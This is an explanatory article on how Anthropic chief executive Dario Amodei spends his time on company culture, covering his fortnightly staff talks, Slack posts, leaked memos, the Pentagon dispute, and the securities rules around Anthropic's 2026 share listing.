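# How Dario Amodei manages Anthropic's culture through rapid growth and a stock-market listing

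## What Amodei said, when he said it, and the company he was describing

Dario Amodei is the chief executive and a co-founder of Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the AI model Claude. In the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him how a technology executive comes to write 50-page memos. Amodei connected the habit to Anthropic's culture and said he probably spends "a third, maybe 40%" of his time making sure that culture is good. Culture here means the shared beliefs and habits that govern how people in a company work together and what they will refuse to do.

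Anthropic had about 2,500 employees at the time. By the end of September it had roughly twice as many and was weeks away from a share sale that would make its founders multi-billionaires. Growth and sudden wealth make it harder for most companies to hold to their purpose, and Anthropic's purpose is unusual. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a company that "built itself around the fear that AI could end humanity".

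### Anthropic and its founders

Amodei took a doctorate in biophysics at Princeton and worked at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI laboratories, before moving to OpenAI. According to ABC News' *Who is Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic?* (2026), he was OpenAI's vice-president of research and helped lead the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3, two predecessors of ChatGPT. His sister Daniela was vice-president of safety and policy. The two left around the turn of 2020–21 and started Anthropic with five others. Contrary Research lists Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Sam McCandlish and Benjamin Mann among the colleagues who joined them. Estadão's *Quem é Dario Amodei, o CEO da Anthropic* puts the founding four weeks after Amodei's departure. Daniela Amodei is now Anthropic's president and, by her brother's account, runs the company day to day.

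The reasons they left are harder to document than the date. The technology news site The Information interviewed investors, employees and former employees for a long profile of Amodei, which appeared in Chinese translation as 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026). According to the profile, Amodei's safety team at OpenAI worried before GPT-3's training began that the model might reach AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work). This worry held up a $1 billion investment from Microsoft for months. While OpenAI was still encouraging its staff to publish their research, Amodei pushed for a review of findings that might be dangerous to release, and he made much of his own team's code and many of its chat channels private. He had also long feared that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, would end up controlling the most powerful AI systems.

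Disagreement over safety and distrust of the person in charge seem the most likely reasons for the split, though this is an inference from how Amodei behaved at OpenAI, not the founders' own explanation. He now says he can be "entirely unfiltered" with staff at Anthropic, on the condition that the company hires people he trusts, so the private channels do not necessarily contradict the frankness he describes.

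Claude is a large language model, a program that learns from an enormous amount of text and can then answer questions, write, and carry out long tasks such as programming. Anthropic sells it to individual developers and to large companies, including banks and drug makers. Sales have grown at a rate that Amodei called bizarre. He told Patel that revenue went from zero to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic could raise $100bn, ten times Europe's largest listing in decades*, gives an annualised figure of $65 billion for July 2026. This figure projects a full year of sales from recent results, so it is not exactly comparable with the yearly totals.

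Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance" of advanced AI for the long-term good of humanity. This is roughly what Amodei means by "the mission".

### The share sale and the race

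An initial public offering, or IPO, is a company's first sale of shares to the general public, after which they trade on a stock exchange. Before an American IPO, the company files a prospectus, known as a Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator. The prospectus describes the company's finances, who controls it and what could go wrong. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft but had not yet set the number of shares or the price. The public version followed on 26 October.

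Market value is the share price times the number of shares. A listed company's share price is updated throughout the trading day, while a private company's is usually whatever investors paid in the latest funding round. A private company's market value can therefore stay the same for months and then jump.

Journalists mostly use "the AI race" to mean the competition between Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and a few others to build the most capable models and win customers for them. Amodei thinks the stakes go well beyond market share. He told Patel he was about 90% confident that within ten years AI would amount to "a country of geniuses in a data center", and he expects it much sooner. If he is right, it matters a great deal which companies are in front and how they behave. Olson's column *Anthropic's Dario Amodei can't always have his way* (2026) notes that he has also long described Anthropic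 as leading a "race to the top" on safety standards. He hopes a careful company at the frontier will push its rivals to be careful too. He and Patel also spent a good part of the interview on the contest between the United States and China, which bears much less on how Anthropic treats its staff.

### One remark, three news stories

Many readers first saw the 40% remark in an October 2026 Fortune story about a chief executive steering his company towards an enormous IPO. Amodei had made it on Patel's podcast, which came out on 13 February that year, more than three months before Anthropic sent the regulator even a draft of its prospectus. The remark was part of his answer to the last real question of a long conversation, and nothing in that answer concerned an IPO, a share price or the company's value.

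Fortune published the story three times, each time under Marco Quiroz-Gutierrez's byline. The original was *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says he spends up to 40% of his time* (2026). *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei spends up to 40% of his time* followed in June, and *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei is steering a possible $2 trillion IPO* in October. Amodei's quotations barely change between versions, although the company does.

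| Fortune's story | Employees | Value of the company | Basis of that value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February 2026 | 2,500 | $380 billion | Funding round, February |
| 7 June 2026 | 2,500 | $965 billion | Funding round, May |
| 17 October 2026 | 3,500 | "could reach $2 trillion" | Investors' forecasts for the IPO |

Fortune's June version ends with a note that an earlier one ran in February, and its October version dates the interview to February in the third sentence. Still, a reader who saw only the October headline would think that Amodei was giving 40% of his time to culture while preparing an IPO. He may have been, but the remark is evidence about the winter. The company was then less than half the size, and its latest funding round, which Sacra dates to 12 February, had closed one day before the podcast appeared.

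The table also mixes valuations at which investors paid for shares, $380 billion and $965 billion, with a forecast of $2 trillion. *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) traces the forecast to six of the company's backers, who told the Financial Times in August what valuation they expected from an autumn listing. Several investors said that senior executives had not settled on a target even in private. By the day the prospectus became public, investors' expectations had fallen to between $1.5 trillion and $1.75 trillion, according to The Irish Times' *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing* (2026).

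### What the headlines added

Fortune quoted Amodei accurately, but the sentences around the quotations were all stronger than what he said, and those were the sentences that spread.

In all three versions, Amodei spends "almost half his time" on culture, but he actually said "probably" and "a third, maybe 40%". In a 60-hour week, that would be 20 to 24 hours, compared with 30 for half. He was guessing, and gave no sign that he had checked his calendar.

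All three also open with Amodei saying that the most important thing he does each day has nothing to do with training models or shipping products, but in his answer to Patel he doesn't rank his work by importance. He says that as Anthropic has grown it has become harder to be involved in every detail of the models and products, that he still tries "as much as possible", and that culture is "very leveraged", meaning that an hour he spends on it affects many people. This is a claim about where his time has the most effect, and he could make it while thinking that the models matter more.

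The largest addition is in the February headline, which calls culture "the only thing that will win the AI race". For the June version, Fortune added "he says" before the phrase in the title it supplied for search engines and social media. In his answer about culture, Amodei doesn't mention the race or winning. The closest he comes is his closing thought that a good culture makes people "more than the sum of their parts" and makes the company more likely to accomplish its mission.

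Earlier in the same interview, Amodei described what he thinks drives progress in AI. He recalled a list of seven things from a document he wrote in 2017, including raw computing power, the quantity and quality of data, and the length of training, and said that cleverness and new techniques matter very little by comparison. Culture is not on the list, but the list covers what makes a model capable rather than what makes a company succeed, so he can hold both views without contradiction. Still, it would be strange for someone who believes it to think that culture alone decides who wins. By October, the phrase was no longer in Fortune's headline.

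### How many people work there

The headcounts also need correcting. Amodei himself gave the figure of 2,500 in February. Fortune still reported it in the present tense in June, though the company had since raised another $65 billion, so the number was probably left over from the earlier version of the story. The October version gave 3,500. The prospectus became public nine days later, and press reports of it put the workforce at about 5,300 on 30 September 2026.

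The prospectus figure of 5,300 employees is the better one for the autumn. It applies to a specific day, and a company is legally liable for what it tells investors in a prospectus. Fortune gave neither a date nor a source for its figure of 3,500. The prospectus was not yet public when Fortune published, so its figure is more likely to be out of date than to reflect a real dispute about how many people Anthropic employs.

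Growing from 2,500 to 3,500 employees is fast, but growing from 2,500 to 5,300 in under eight months means that at least 2,800 of the employees at the end of September, more than half, had joined since Amodei described the company to Patel. The true share must be higher, since some of the original 2,500 will have left. The people whose culture he praised in February were therefore a minority of the staff by the time of the IPO.

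### What Amodei means by a good culture

Amodei describes a good culture as one in which people like working at the company and think of themselves as one team. They work together "instead of against each other", and do not try to get ahead at a colleague's expense. They feel the mission and believe that the company is sincere about it. He seems to care most that "everyone has faith that everyone else there is working for the right reason".

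Amodei defines Anthropic's culture partly by contrast with some other AI companies, which he declined to name. He sees "decoherence" there, with people fighting and backstabbing one another, and thinks it has got worse as those companies have grown. He says Anthropic has done an "extraordinarily good job, even if not perfect" of avoiding it. This is a chief executive's view of his own company and his competitors, and he gave Patel no measurements of either. He did mention that Anthropic surveys its staff and that he writes replies to the worries that come up. He shares the credit with his sister, the other founders and the people they hire, but sees it as his particular job to explain what the company is for, which he does in writing and in a talk to all the staff every two weeks.

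That description covers only how colleagues regard one another and the company, and leaves out what the company will refuse to do, which is the other half of culture as defined above. A company could fully meet Amodei's standard, with every employee trusting every other employee's motives, and still release a dangerous model. A company whose staff quarrelled bitterly over each release and delayed half of them would fail his standard but be rather safer.

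The mission includes the word "responsible", so people who sincerely believe in it are likely to care about safety. An employee who joined out of fear of what AI might do is more likely to object to a reckless decision than one who joined for the shares. But people who agree on the mission can still disagree about most of the hard questions, starting with how much risk is responsible when a rival may go ahead anyway. Amodei said as much when he described staff "debating and discussing how best to accomplish the mission". It is also unclear how faith in everyone's motives affects someone who objects. It might make speaking up easier, because colleagues will assume good intentions, or it might equally make an objection sound like an accusation.

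Several events in 2026 show that Anthropic's cohesion and its caution are separate matters, and not all of them count against the company. In the same month as the podcast, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules on the safeguards it applies as its models become more capable. It dropped a pledge to stop training models beyond a certain level of capability unless it could guarantee that its safety measures were adequate. Anthropic blamed competitive pressure and the lack of regulation, while critics saw a retreat from its founding identity. In September, Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown of AI development. Neither decision reveals much about whether people at Anthropic get along. By late November, as Nolan reported, the company was losing allies in the safety movement that had helped to create it. They included effective altruists, whose movement uses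 evidence to decide how to do the most good and supplied many of Anthropic's early staff. A workforce can stay united through a break like that, or even become more united if the people who disagree leave.

Anthropic has since become a listed company: its shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026.

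## Deciding how much of the chief executive's time goes to culture

Amodei told Patel that he can no longer follow every detail, and his case for spending so much time on culture starts there. Employees therefore make most of the company's decisions without him. An hour spent making sure that everyone knows what the company is for and trusts the people around them might improve thousands of decisions he will never hear about, while an hour on one product improves just that product.

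*How CEOs Manage Time* (2018), by Porter and Nohria of Harvard Business School, makes much the same argument about large companies in general. They think chief executives cannot make or even approve most decisions, so good ones work through strategy, culture and processes that help everyone else choose well. They add that a chief executive who spends too much time making decisions directly will look like a micromanager and weaken employees' initiative.

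Leverage depends on effect as well as reach, so a talk to 2,500 people achieves nothing if it changes none of them. Some technical decisions also have wide reach, such as the choice to release a model, which affects every customer at once. Amodei's argument is a good reason not to try to follow every detail, which nobody could do at a company that size anyway, but a much weaker reason not to spend a few more hours on the largest decision of the month.

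### Thirty-five seconds each

Amodei didn't tell Patel how many hours he works, but if he works 60 hours a week, 40% is 24 hours. Divided equally, that is about 35 seconds a week for each of 2,500 employees, or 16 seconds for each of the 5,300 employed in late September.

He therefore cannot rely mainly on individual conversations. Fifteen minutes with each of 2,500 people would take 625 hours, or all his time for culture for 26 weeks. Fifteen minutes with each person who joined between mid-February and the end of September would have taken at least 700 of the roughly 785 hours he had for culture over those months.

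Amodei needs methods that take no more of his time as headcount grows. A one-hour talk takes him an hour whether 500 or 5,000 people listen, and a written message takes no longer to write for a larger staff. Both also bypass the management chain, which he described as "six levels deep". If managers at each level passed on nine-tenths of what they heard (a figure invented for illustration), only about half of a message would reach the bottom.

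Choosing leaders is the other method with enough reach. Porter and Nohria argue that employees learn what a chief executive values from who gets hired, promoted or fired. One appointment can help or harm hundreds of people for years. Looking back on their first years, the executives in the study most often regretted setting too low a standard for their direct reports.

The fortnightly talk takes up very little of the 24 hours. It averages half an hour a week, and even eight hours of preparation for each talk would bring the total to only four and a half hours a week. Writing to staff takes more, and meetings with other leaders presumably take much of the rest, but Amodei gave no breakdown.

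### One direct report

Few chief executives could spend 24 hours a week on culture. Amodei can because his sister Daniela runs the company day to day. In *Dario Amodei has only 1 direct report, his chief of staff* (Fortune, 18 June), Fore (2026) wrote that every other senior leader reports to Daniela. By comparison, the average chief executive manages around ten people directly.

Fore took Amodei's comments from a Bloomberg interview. In the resulting film, *Inside Anthropic* (2026), the journalist Emily Chang suggests to Amodei that nobody reports to him and that it sounds like "a pretty sweet job". He calls the arrangement "incredibly freeing". He also rejects the idea that his sister does all the work. As an example, he cites what he "went through with DOW", the Department of War (the Pentagon), which had demanded that Anthropic drop its limits on military use of Claude.

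Porter and Nohria's figures give a rough idea of how much time the arrangement could save. The chief executives they studied spent 70% of their working time with people inside the company, and at least one direct report was present for 46% of that time. That is about 32% of all their working time, or 20 hours a week, and close to the third that Amodei gives as his lower estimate of the time he spends on culture. The real saving must be smaller, since he surely still meets the executives who report to his sister.

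Eric Y. Lee, a management professor at Texas A&M University, offered Fore a different explanation. He guessed that Anthropic's top team has fewer roles, levels and areas of expertise than that of the chip maker Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, has about 60 direct reports. Anthropic is much smaller, with 2,300 employees at the end of 2025 compared with Nvidia's 42,000. But a simpler company still needs someone to manage its executives. At Anthropic, Daniela Amodei has taken over that work, which has probably grown with the headcount since Lee commented.

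Huang and Amodei both get their thinking to many people without a long chain of managers in between, though Huang does it by managing more people, while Amodei gives talks and manages almost no one. Huang prefers large group meetings to one-on-one sessions, because executives can then learn from the feedback he gives their peers.

In Amodei's version, the 40% figure doesn't account for the influence his sister Daniela may have on culture. If senior leaders report to her, she presumably judges their work and has a large say in whom Anthropic promotes. Porter and Nohria say those choices do a great deal to shape a culture. Dario explains the company's values to the staff, but Daniela may have more influence over whether a manager who ignores them keeps the job.

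### What other chief executives' diaries show

Porter and Nohria began their study in 2006 and tracked 27 chief executives, 25 men and two women, for 13 weeks each. The executives' companies were mostly public and had average annual revenue of $13.1 billion. Each executive's assistant recorded how the executive spent time around the clock, in 15-minute blocks, and regularly checked the entries with the executive. The executives worked 62.5 hours a week on average, and Porter and Nohria sorted much of that time by purpose.

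| Purpose | Share of working time | Hours in a 62.5-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews of departments and business units | 25% | 15.6 |
| Developing people and relationships | 25% | 15.6 |
| Strategy | 21% | 13.1 |
| Fitting structure and culture to the business | 16% | 10.0 |
| Mergers and acquisitions | 4% | 2.5 |

Whether Amodei spends an unusual share of his time on culture depends on how culture is defined. His share is at least twice the 16% these executives averaged, and their figure also includes organisational structure. But he means something broader by culture than the study does. Much of what he described to Patel, such as colleagues trusting one another and working as a team, could also count as developing people and relationships. Adding that category brings the executives' average to 41%, almost exactly his figure. He also includes explaining the company's strategy, and adding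 all strategy work raises their average to 62%, which is above his figure.

Even with an agreed definition, the numbers would not be comparable. In the study, an assistant assigned each block of time to a category soon after it happened, while Amodei was summing up an unspecified period from memory. A meeting about who should lead a research team might concern culture, hiring and research, and someone relying on memory can easily count the whole hour towards the one he cares about most. Amodei had also just told Patel about writing a long public essay over the winter break, and it is unclear whether he counts that as culture.

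Chief executives can misjudge how they spend their time. Participants in Porter and Nohria's study spent 3% of their time with investors, and most had believed it was more. Most were also dismayed to find that they spent only 3% with customers. Amodei's guess could be wrong in either direction, but people probably tend to overestimate the time they give to work they are proud of.

The study's 27 executives were not a random sample, because all were new to the job and had attended the same Harvard workshop. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was not far below the average for their companies, but Amodei is a founder whose workforce doubled within months. The averages also hide wide variation in the share of time executives spent on their own priorities, which ranged from 14% to 80%.

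Other researchers have made different compromises. Henry Mintzberg's 1973 study followed five chief executives for five days each. VoxEU's *How do CEOs spend their time?* criticises John Kotter's well-known work for similar limitations, since Kotter recorded 15 general managers for 35 hours each and did not choose their companies at random. Raffaella Sadun's 2017 study surveyed 1,114 chief executives in six countries by daily phone calls, but it covered only one week, which is a short time to judge a job that can change completely in a crisis.

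Porter and Nohria's diaries record how chief executives spent their hours, but they don't show whether time spent on culture makes a company perform better. Even a strong correlation would be hard to interpret, because a chief executive has more time for culture when the company is doing well. Anthropic's revenue grew roughly tenfold in 2025, which could be a result of the time Amodei spends on culture or the reason he has that time.

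### How the arrangement could fail

The most obvious danger is that Amodei loses touch with technical decisions. If he spends 40% of a 60-hour week on culture and the average 30% on people outside the company, he has 18 hours left for models, products, safety research and finance. His outside commitments are probably heavier than average, given the Pentagon dispute. Because he led research at OpenAI, he starts with more technical knowledge than most chief executives, but knowledge of AI goes out of date quickly.

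Amodei described a version of this problem to Patel. He worries that someone will hand him a half-page memo and give him two minutes to choose between two options, and that the choice will turn out to be "the most consequential thing ever". He blamed the speed of events, with 30 other decisions to make on the same day, rather than the time he spends on culture. Still, the less he knows about a question beforehand, the more his answer depends on whoever wrote the memo. Signs of trouble would include Anthropic reversing major technical decisions soon after making them, or Amodei learning of serious problems from customers before his own researchers tell him.

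The arrangement also depends on two siblings continuing to agree. Fore notes that a chief executive with few direct reports has to trust the leaders below a great deal, and the Amodeis trust each other unusually well. According to *Inside Anthropic*, they share a home in San Francisco with Daniela's husband. When Chang asks who wins their arguments, the answer is "No one". All seven of Anthropic's founders were still at the company when Bloomberg made the film, which is rare among AI companies and suggests the trust extends beyond the family.

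But an executive who disagrees with Daniela can appeal only to her brother, and one who disagrees with him has to go through her. She also chairs the board, according to Anthropic's prospectus, and boards normally supervise the chief executive. Trustees with no financial stake in the company can elect most of the directors, which should help. Even so, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the founders to largely keep running Anthropic indefinitely.

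If the partnership weakened, outsiders might first notice senior people leaving with complaints about who was in charge, or Dario quietly taking on more direct reports. Either partner's departure would be harder to handle. A new president would have to manage nearly every executive without the lifelong relationship that makes the arrangement work, and a new chief executive would take on a job designed around Dario. Investors have had some warning of how much depends on him. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, reports that the prospectus lists his reputation among its risk factors.

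Finally, almost everything a chief executive does affects how people work together, so Amodei could truthfully count a budget dispute, a job interview or a product review as time spent on culture. Nobody could then learn his priorities from the 40% figure. One sign of this would be that the figure stayed the same even in months when the Pentagon or the share sale must have taken up much of his time. Another would be that he couldn't name a meeting that didn't count.

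This failure is the easiest to check for. Amodei's chief of staff could write down in advance what counts as culture, record Amodei's calendar in 15-minute blocks for 13 weeks, and see whether culture's share of his time is closer to 40% or 16%.

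## Telling thousands of employees what the leaders think

Employees call Amodei's fortnightly talk the Dario Vision Quest, or DVQ. He told Patel that he resisted the name because it made him sound as if he were "going off and smoking peyote", but it stuck.

For each talk he brings a three- or four-page document covering three or four topics, which might include something happening inside the company, a model or product it is working on, the rest of the industry, or geopolitics as it bears on AI. He talks through the document for an hour, explaining what he and the other leaders think, and then takes questions. The business site Founded adds that he writes the document himself and uses no slides. It also says that 2,500 people pause their work to dial in. That figure is probably too high, since Amodei said only that "a large fraction" of the company attends, in person or online.

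Amodei must be expanding on his four-page document for most of the hour, because it holds perhaps 2,000 words, which take about 13 minutes to read aloud. Employees hear something closer to his actual thinking than a prepared statement would be, but nobody can check most of it beforehand.

Between talks, he posts in his own Slack channel, where he shares thoughts about the company, answers employees' questions and responds to worries raised in internal surveys. He told Patel he wouldn't call the posts essays, although one that reached the press ran to 1,600 words. According to Founded, his long posts draw equally long replies, and together the posts and replies form a running archive of the company's debates. That archive may be more useful than the talks to the thousands of people who joined during 2026, because they could read how the leaders reasoned about decisions made before they arrived.

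### Why he goes around his managers

Amodei prefers to communicate with employees directly rather than pass messages down six levels of managers. When part of a message gets lost on the way down, it is usually the reasoning. A manager who hears that Anthropic turned down a contract because of one clause about bulk data will reliably pass on the decision, but the clause and any doubts the leaders had may be left out by the second retelling. Employees who know only the decision can follow it, but they can't apply the reasoning to a case nobody foresaw.

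Amodei also said he is so direct because he wants "a reputation of telling the company the truth", which includes acknowledging problems and avoiding "corpo speak". That is his term for the defensive language companies often need in public, where some listeners will interpret anything in bad faith.

Employees learn more from a chief executive's praise if he also admits to failures. Suppose eight projects in ten go well. If he calls every project a success, employees learn nothing from his praise, because the chance that a praised project went well is still 80%. If he admits to half of the failures, the chance rises to 89%, and if he admits to all of them, it is 100%.

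The argument only works if employees can sometimes tell when he is misleading them. Anthropic's researchers can see whether a training run is going badly, but very few employees can observe negotiations with the Pentagon or a foreign investment fund. A leader could also build trust by admitting small faults and then use that trust to hide a large one. Nothing suggests that Amodei has done this, but employees who trusted him would find it hard to notice.

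### Hearing the truth and telling it

Amodei's account is mostly about his own frankness, though readers could easily take it as a description of everyone's. A chief executive can be completely frank for an hour in front of people who would never dare to contradict him.

In *Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice* (2007), a study of 3,149 employees and 223 managers in a restaurant chain, James Detert and Ethan Burris compared leading through an inspiring vision with being open to suggestions from below. Openness was more consistently related to whether employees suggested improvements, and how safe employees felt speaking up explained the link. The findings may not apply to AI researchers, and a correlation doesn't establish cause. Still, the DVQ is mainly a way to communicate a vision, as its name suggests. If Anthropic's employees do speak freely, the questions afterwards and the replies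 on Slack probably contribute more to that than the hour-long talk.

Fortune's Quiroz-Gutierrez likens Amodei's bluntness to "radical transparency", the management style of Ray Dalio, who founded the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates. The comparison is fairly loose, because Dalio's system depended on employees criticising one another and him. Amodei tells his staff what he thinks, but he has not described any requirement that they grade it. Bridgewater recorded most of its meetings so that other staff could watch them, and employees rated their colleagues during meetings with an app called the Dot Collector. In a 2017 TED talk, Dalio showed an email from an employee who had given him a D-minus for his performance in a meeting.

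Dalio argues that honest criticism raises a company's standards, and the email is decent evidence that at least one person felt able to deliver it. But Alexandra Stevenson and Matthew Goldstein reported in The New York Times in 2016 that an employee had called the firm a "cauldron of fear and intimidation" in a complaint to Connecticut's human rights commission. In *The Fund* (2023), the journalist Rob Copeland describes staff adjusting the ratings so that Dalio stayed on top. If Copeland is right, a company can require criticism of everybody and still protect one person from it, though Dalio has dismissed the book as sensational and inaccurate. Neither side measures candour, so it would be too strong to conclude that radical transparency silenced people.

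Anthropic seems to have avoided the surveillance, which Bridgewater's critics disliked most, but its channels carry far more from leaders to employees than the other way. Unlike talking, listening takes more of Amodei's time as the company grows. He hasn't said how long the questions after a DVQ last or how many Slack replies he gets, but if the questions last half an hour and each takes three minutes, ten people out of 5,300 get an answer. Slack is better, but if 1% of those employees each write a 200-word reply to one post, he has more than 10,000 words to read, which takes about 45 minutes.

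### "More of a religious leader"

The Information's profile, first published in August 2026 as *How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic’s Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley* (Weinberg, Palazzolo and Efrati, 2026), is the fullest outside account of how people around Anthropic see this. In its best-known line, an unnamed major investor says of Amodei, "He’s more of a religious leader than he is a CEO."

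The investor may have meant this less harshly than it sounds. In the profile, the remark follows a description of how Amodei divides his job. He leads through essays and Slack messages and weighs in on large strategic questions, such as whether Anthropic should develop its own chips, but leaves pay, reorganisations and most of the organisation chart to others. It is reasonable to describe that as preaching without administering. The reporters take the comparison further, calling the DVQ his "main pulpit" and describing a "bunkerlike mentality" that confuses outsiders and produces intense loyalty among staff.

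Several investors also complained to The Information that Amodei ignores advice, even from experienced technology executives and about serious threats to the business. In one meeting, a director proposed a publicity campaign about AI's benefits, like those Microsoft and Facebook ran in their boom years. Amodei rejected it because the stakes were "more existential". His willingness to turn down a director is little evidence of how he treats engineers.

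The evidence on engineers is more favourable. Former employees told the reporters that Amodei gives the work a sense of historic purpose, which strengthens their loyalty. A person close to him said that employees can "have an argument with him in Slack" and he will respond "in good faith as a peer". Some employees joke that he has "Sama Derangement Syndrome", after Altman's Twitter handle. Employees who joke about him this way probably don't regard him as infallible, though they may not do it in front of him.

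Among those who spoke under their own names, Brad Carson, a former congressman, praised Amodei most warmly. Carson had suggested that Anthropic keep its donations to his political non-profit anonymous, but Amodei insisted on disclosing them. Carson called him "extremely principled", and added that people could argue about whether the principles were the right ones. Carson is not a neutral source, because Anthropic funds his organisation, but his account is specific and disclosing the donations did expose the company to criticism.

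The claim about arguing on Slack matters most for culture, and it rests on one anonymous person close to Amodei. An example of a decision he reversed because employees objected would be much stronger evidence, since he could answer employees as peers and they could still lose every argument.

### Two messages that got out

At OpenAI, according to the profile, Amodei often wrote memos on a computer with no network connection and gave colleagues printed copies. At Anthropic he posts his thoughts where thousands of people can copy them in seconds. For a long time, surprisingly few of them leaked. In March 2026 the technology journalist Heath (2026), in *Dario's big leak*, wrote that Amodei's long messages to staff "almost never leak", and that he could find only two that had.

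In July 2025, Wired obtained a Slack message in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, and admitted that this would probably enrich "dictators". According to Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI*, he called this "a real downside" and wrote that he was "not thrilled about it", but thought "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle for a business to follow. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* contrasted this with his earlier public position that democracies must be able to set the terms on which powerful AI arrives.

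The leak was embarrassing, but the message is a good example of what Amodei says he is trying to do. He stated the downside of the decision plainly and didn't pretend that it fitted his principles comfortably. An employee who thought the money was tainted could at least argue with the real reason for taking it. The publicity didn't change the policy, and Anthropic went on to take investment from both governments.

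The second message did much more damage. Amodei wrote it on Friday 27 February 2026, two weeks after Patel's interview with him came out. Within hours that day, President Trump announced that federal agencies would stop using Anthropic's products, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a "supply chain risk", and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Information published the message the following Wednesday, 4 March. It is not publicly known who passed it on.

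The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"* summarises the message in detail, much of which was explanation. Amodei told staff that the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if it deleted a phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data", which described exactly the use that worried the company most. He argued that safeguards built into an AI model would do little, because the model can't tell whether a human is supervising a weapon or whether the data it is analysing came from Americans. He also wrote that Palantir, the contractor through which Anthropic served the government, had assumed the company's real problem was unhappy employees who needed placating.

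Amodei filled the rest of the memo with insults, calling OpenAI's safeguards "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" and its employees "sort of a gullible bunch". He wrote that the administration disliked Anthropic partly because the company, unlike Altman, hadn't given Trump "dictator-style praise". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’*, reports a backlash from people who had broadly supported Anthropic in the dispute. Many of the OpenAI employees he had insulted had signed open letters backing Anthropic's limits. Goldman (2026) writes in *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem* that the two chief executives' contempt for each other raised doubts about how far their companies would cooperate on safety.

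How much the leak hurt Anthropic in Washington is harder to judge. Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic's Amodei grows up on the job*, cites people familiar with the matter who said that the White House had been looking for a way to calm things down, and that the message made officials furious and more willing to carry out the threat. Martin Peers, a columnist at The Information, also thought that it endangered a compromise. The leak may well have ended a chance of compromise, but it can't have started the dispute, because Hegseth had announced the designation five days earlier. The formal letter reached Anthropic the day the message appeared, and officials who were already committed to punishing the company had every reason to cite the leak.

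On 5 March, Amodei apologised for the post's tone in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He said that he had written the post within hours of the announcements and that it did not reflect his "careful or considered views". He denied that Anthropic had leaked it or told anyone else to. He called its assessment out of date but withdrew no particular claim.

That apology was probably necessary, but it fits poorly with the promise of an unfiltered leader. Either the post was what Amodei really thought and the apology was corpo speak, or it wasn't and his employees had spent six days with an account of events that he wouldn't stand behind. Most likely, he was angry, meant it when he wrote it, and would have put it differently a week later. An unfiltered message gives staff a leader's first reaction, which is honest in one sense but often not his best judgement. According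 to the profile, a couple of weeks later he visited Jared Kushner and Ivanka Trump in Florida, where they discussed a possible investment by Kushner's firm, though Kushner did not invest. Employees who had taken the post as a statement of policy might have found the trip puzzling.

Albergotti thinks the message was needless because everyone at the company already knew how Amodei felt. That seems true of the insults but not of the rest. Staff could not have learned from his public protest about the disputed phrase, and the explanation would have done little harm if it had leaked alone. Amodei could keep nearly all the value of these posts by being frank about Anthropic's own decisions and more careful when judging other people's characters.

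Growth makes leaks more likely even if new employees are as loyal as old ones. If each employee had a one in 10,000 chance of leaking a given message, the chance that somebody leaked it would be 22% with 2,500 employees and 41% with 5,300. The true chance per person must be far smaller, or Heath would have found many more cases, but the overall chance would still rise with the number of employees.

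### What securities law changes

Two sets of rules affect what a chief executive can tell staff. One covers the sale of shares in an IPO, and the other applies for as long as the company is listed.

Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company that offers shares to the general public before publicly filing its prospectus breaks the law, a breach known as "gun-jumping". The SEC interprets "offer" broadly, to include publicity that might raise interest in the shares. A company may keep releasing the factual information it ordinarily gives customers, and may gauge large institutional investors' interest, but forecasts are risky. Anthropic's confidential draft of 1 June did not count as a public filing, so the strictest rules applied until 26 October. After that, its executives could pitch the shares to investors orally, but written offers still had to meet the legal requirements for a prospectus.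 The customary quiet period lasts until 25 days after an offering, which for Anthropic is mid-December.

A talk to employees about their work isn't an offer of shares, but it can in effect become one if somebody leaks it. In August 2011, while Groupon's IPO was pending, the discount company's chief executive, Andrew Mason, sent his staff a long and very bullish memo defending its finances. The memo reached the press the same day and drew questions from the SEC. The SEC can make a company delay its sale, and buyers may be able to demand their money back if the company broke the rules.

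Once a company is listed, it must follow Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure"), an SEC rule from 2000. A company that gives important unpublished information to investment professionals, or to shareholders who are likely to trade on it, must also make that information public. The rule allows a frank talk to employees who own shares, because it exempts people who owe the company a duty of confidence, as employees do.

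Insider trading law is the main constraint on how much Amodei can share. An employee who learns "material" information at a DVQ may not trade Anthropic's shares until that information is public, or pass it to somebody who will trade on it. Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably care about it when deciding whether to buy or sell. The more Amodei tells the whole company, the more people he turns into insiders at once. Listed companies usually handle this by limiting trading to set windows after quarterly results, and by closing the windows early for anyone who has material information.

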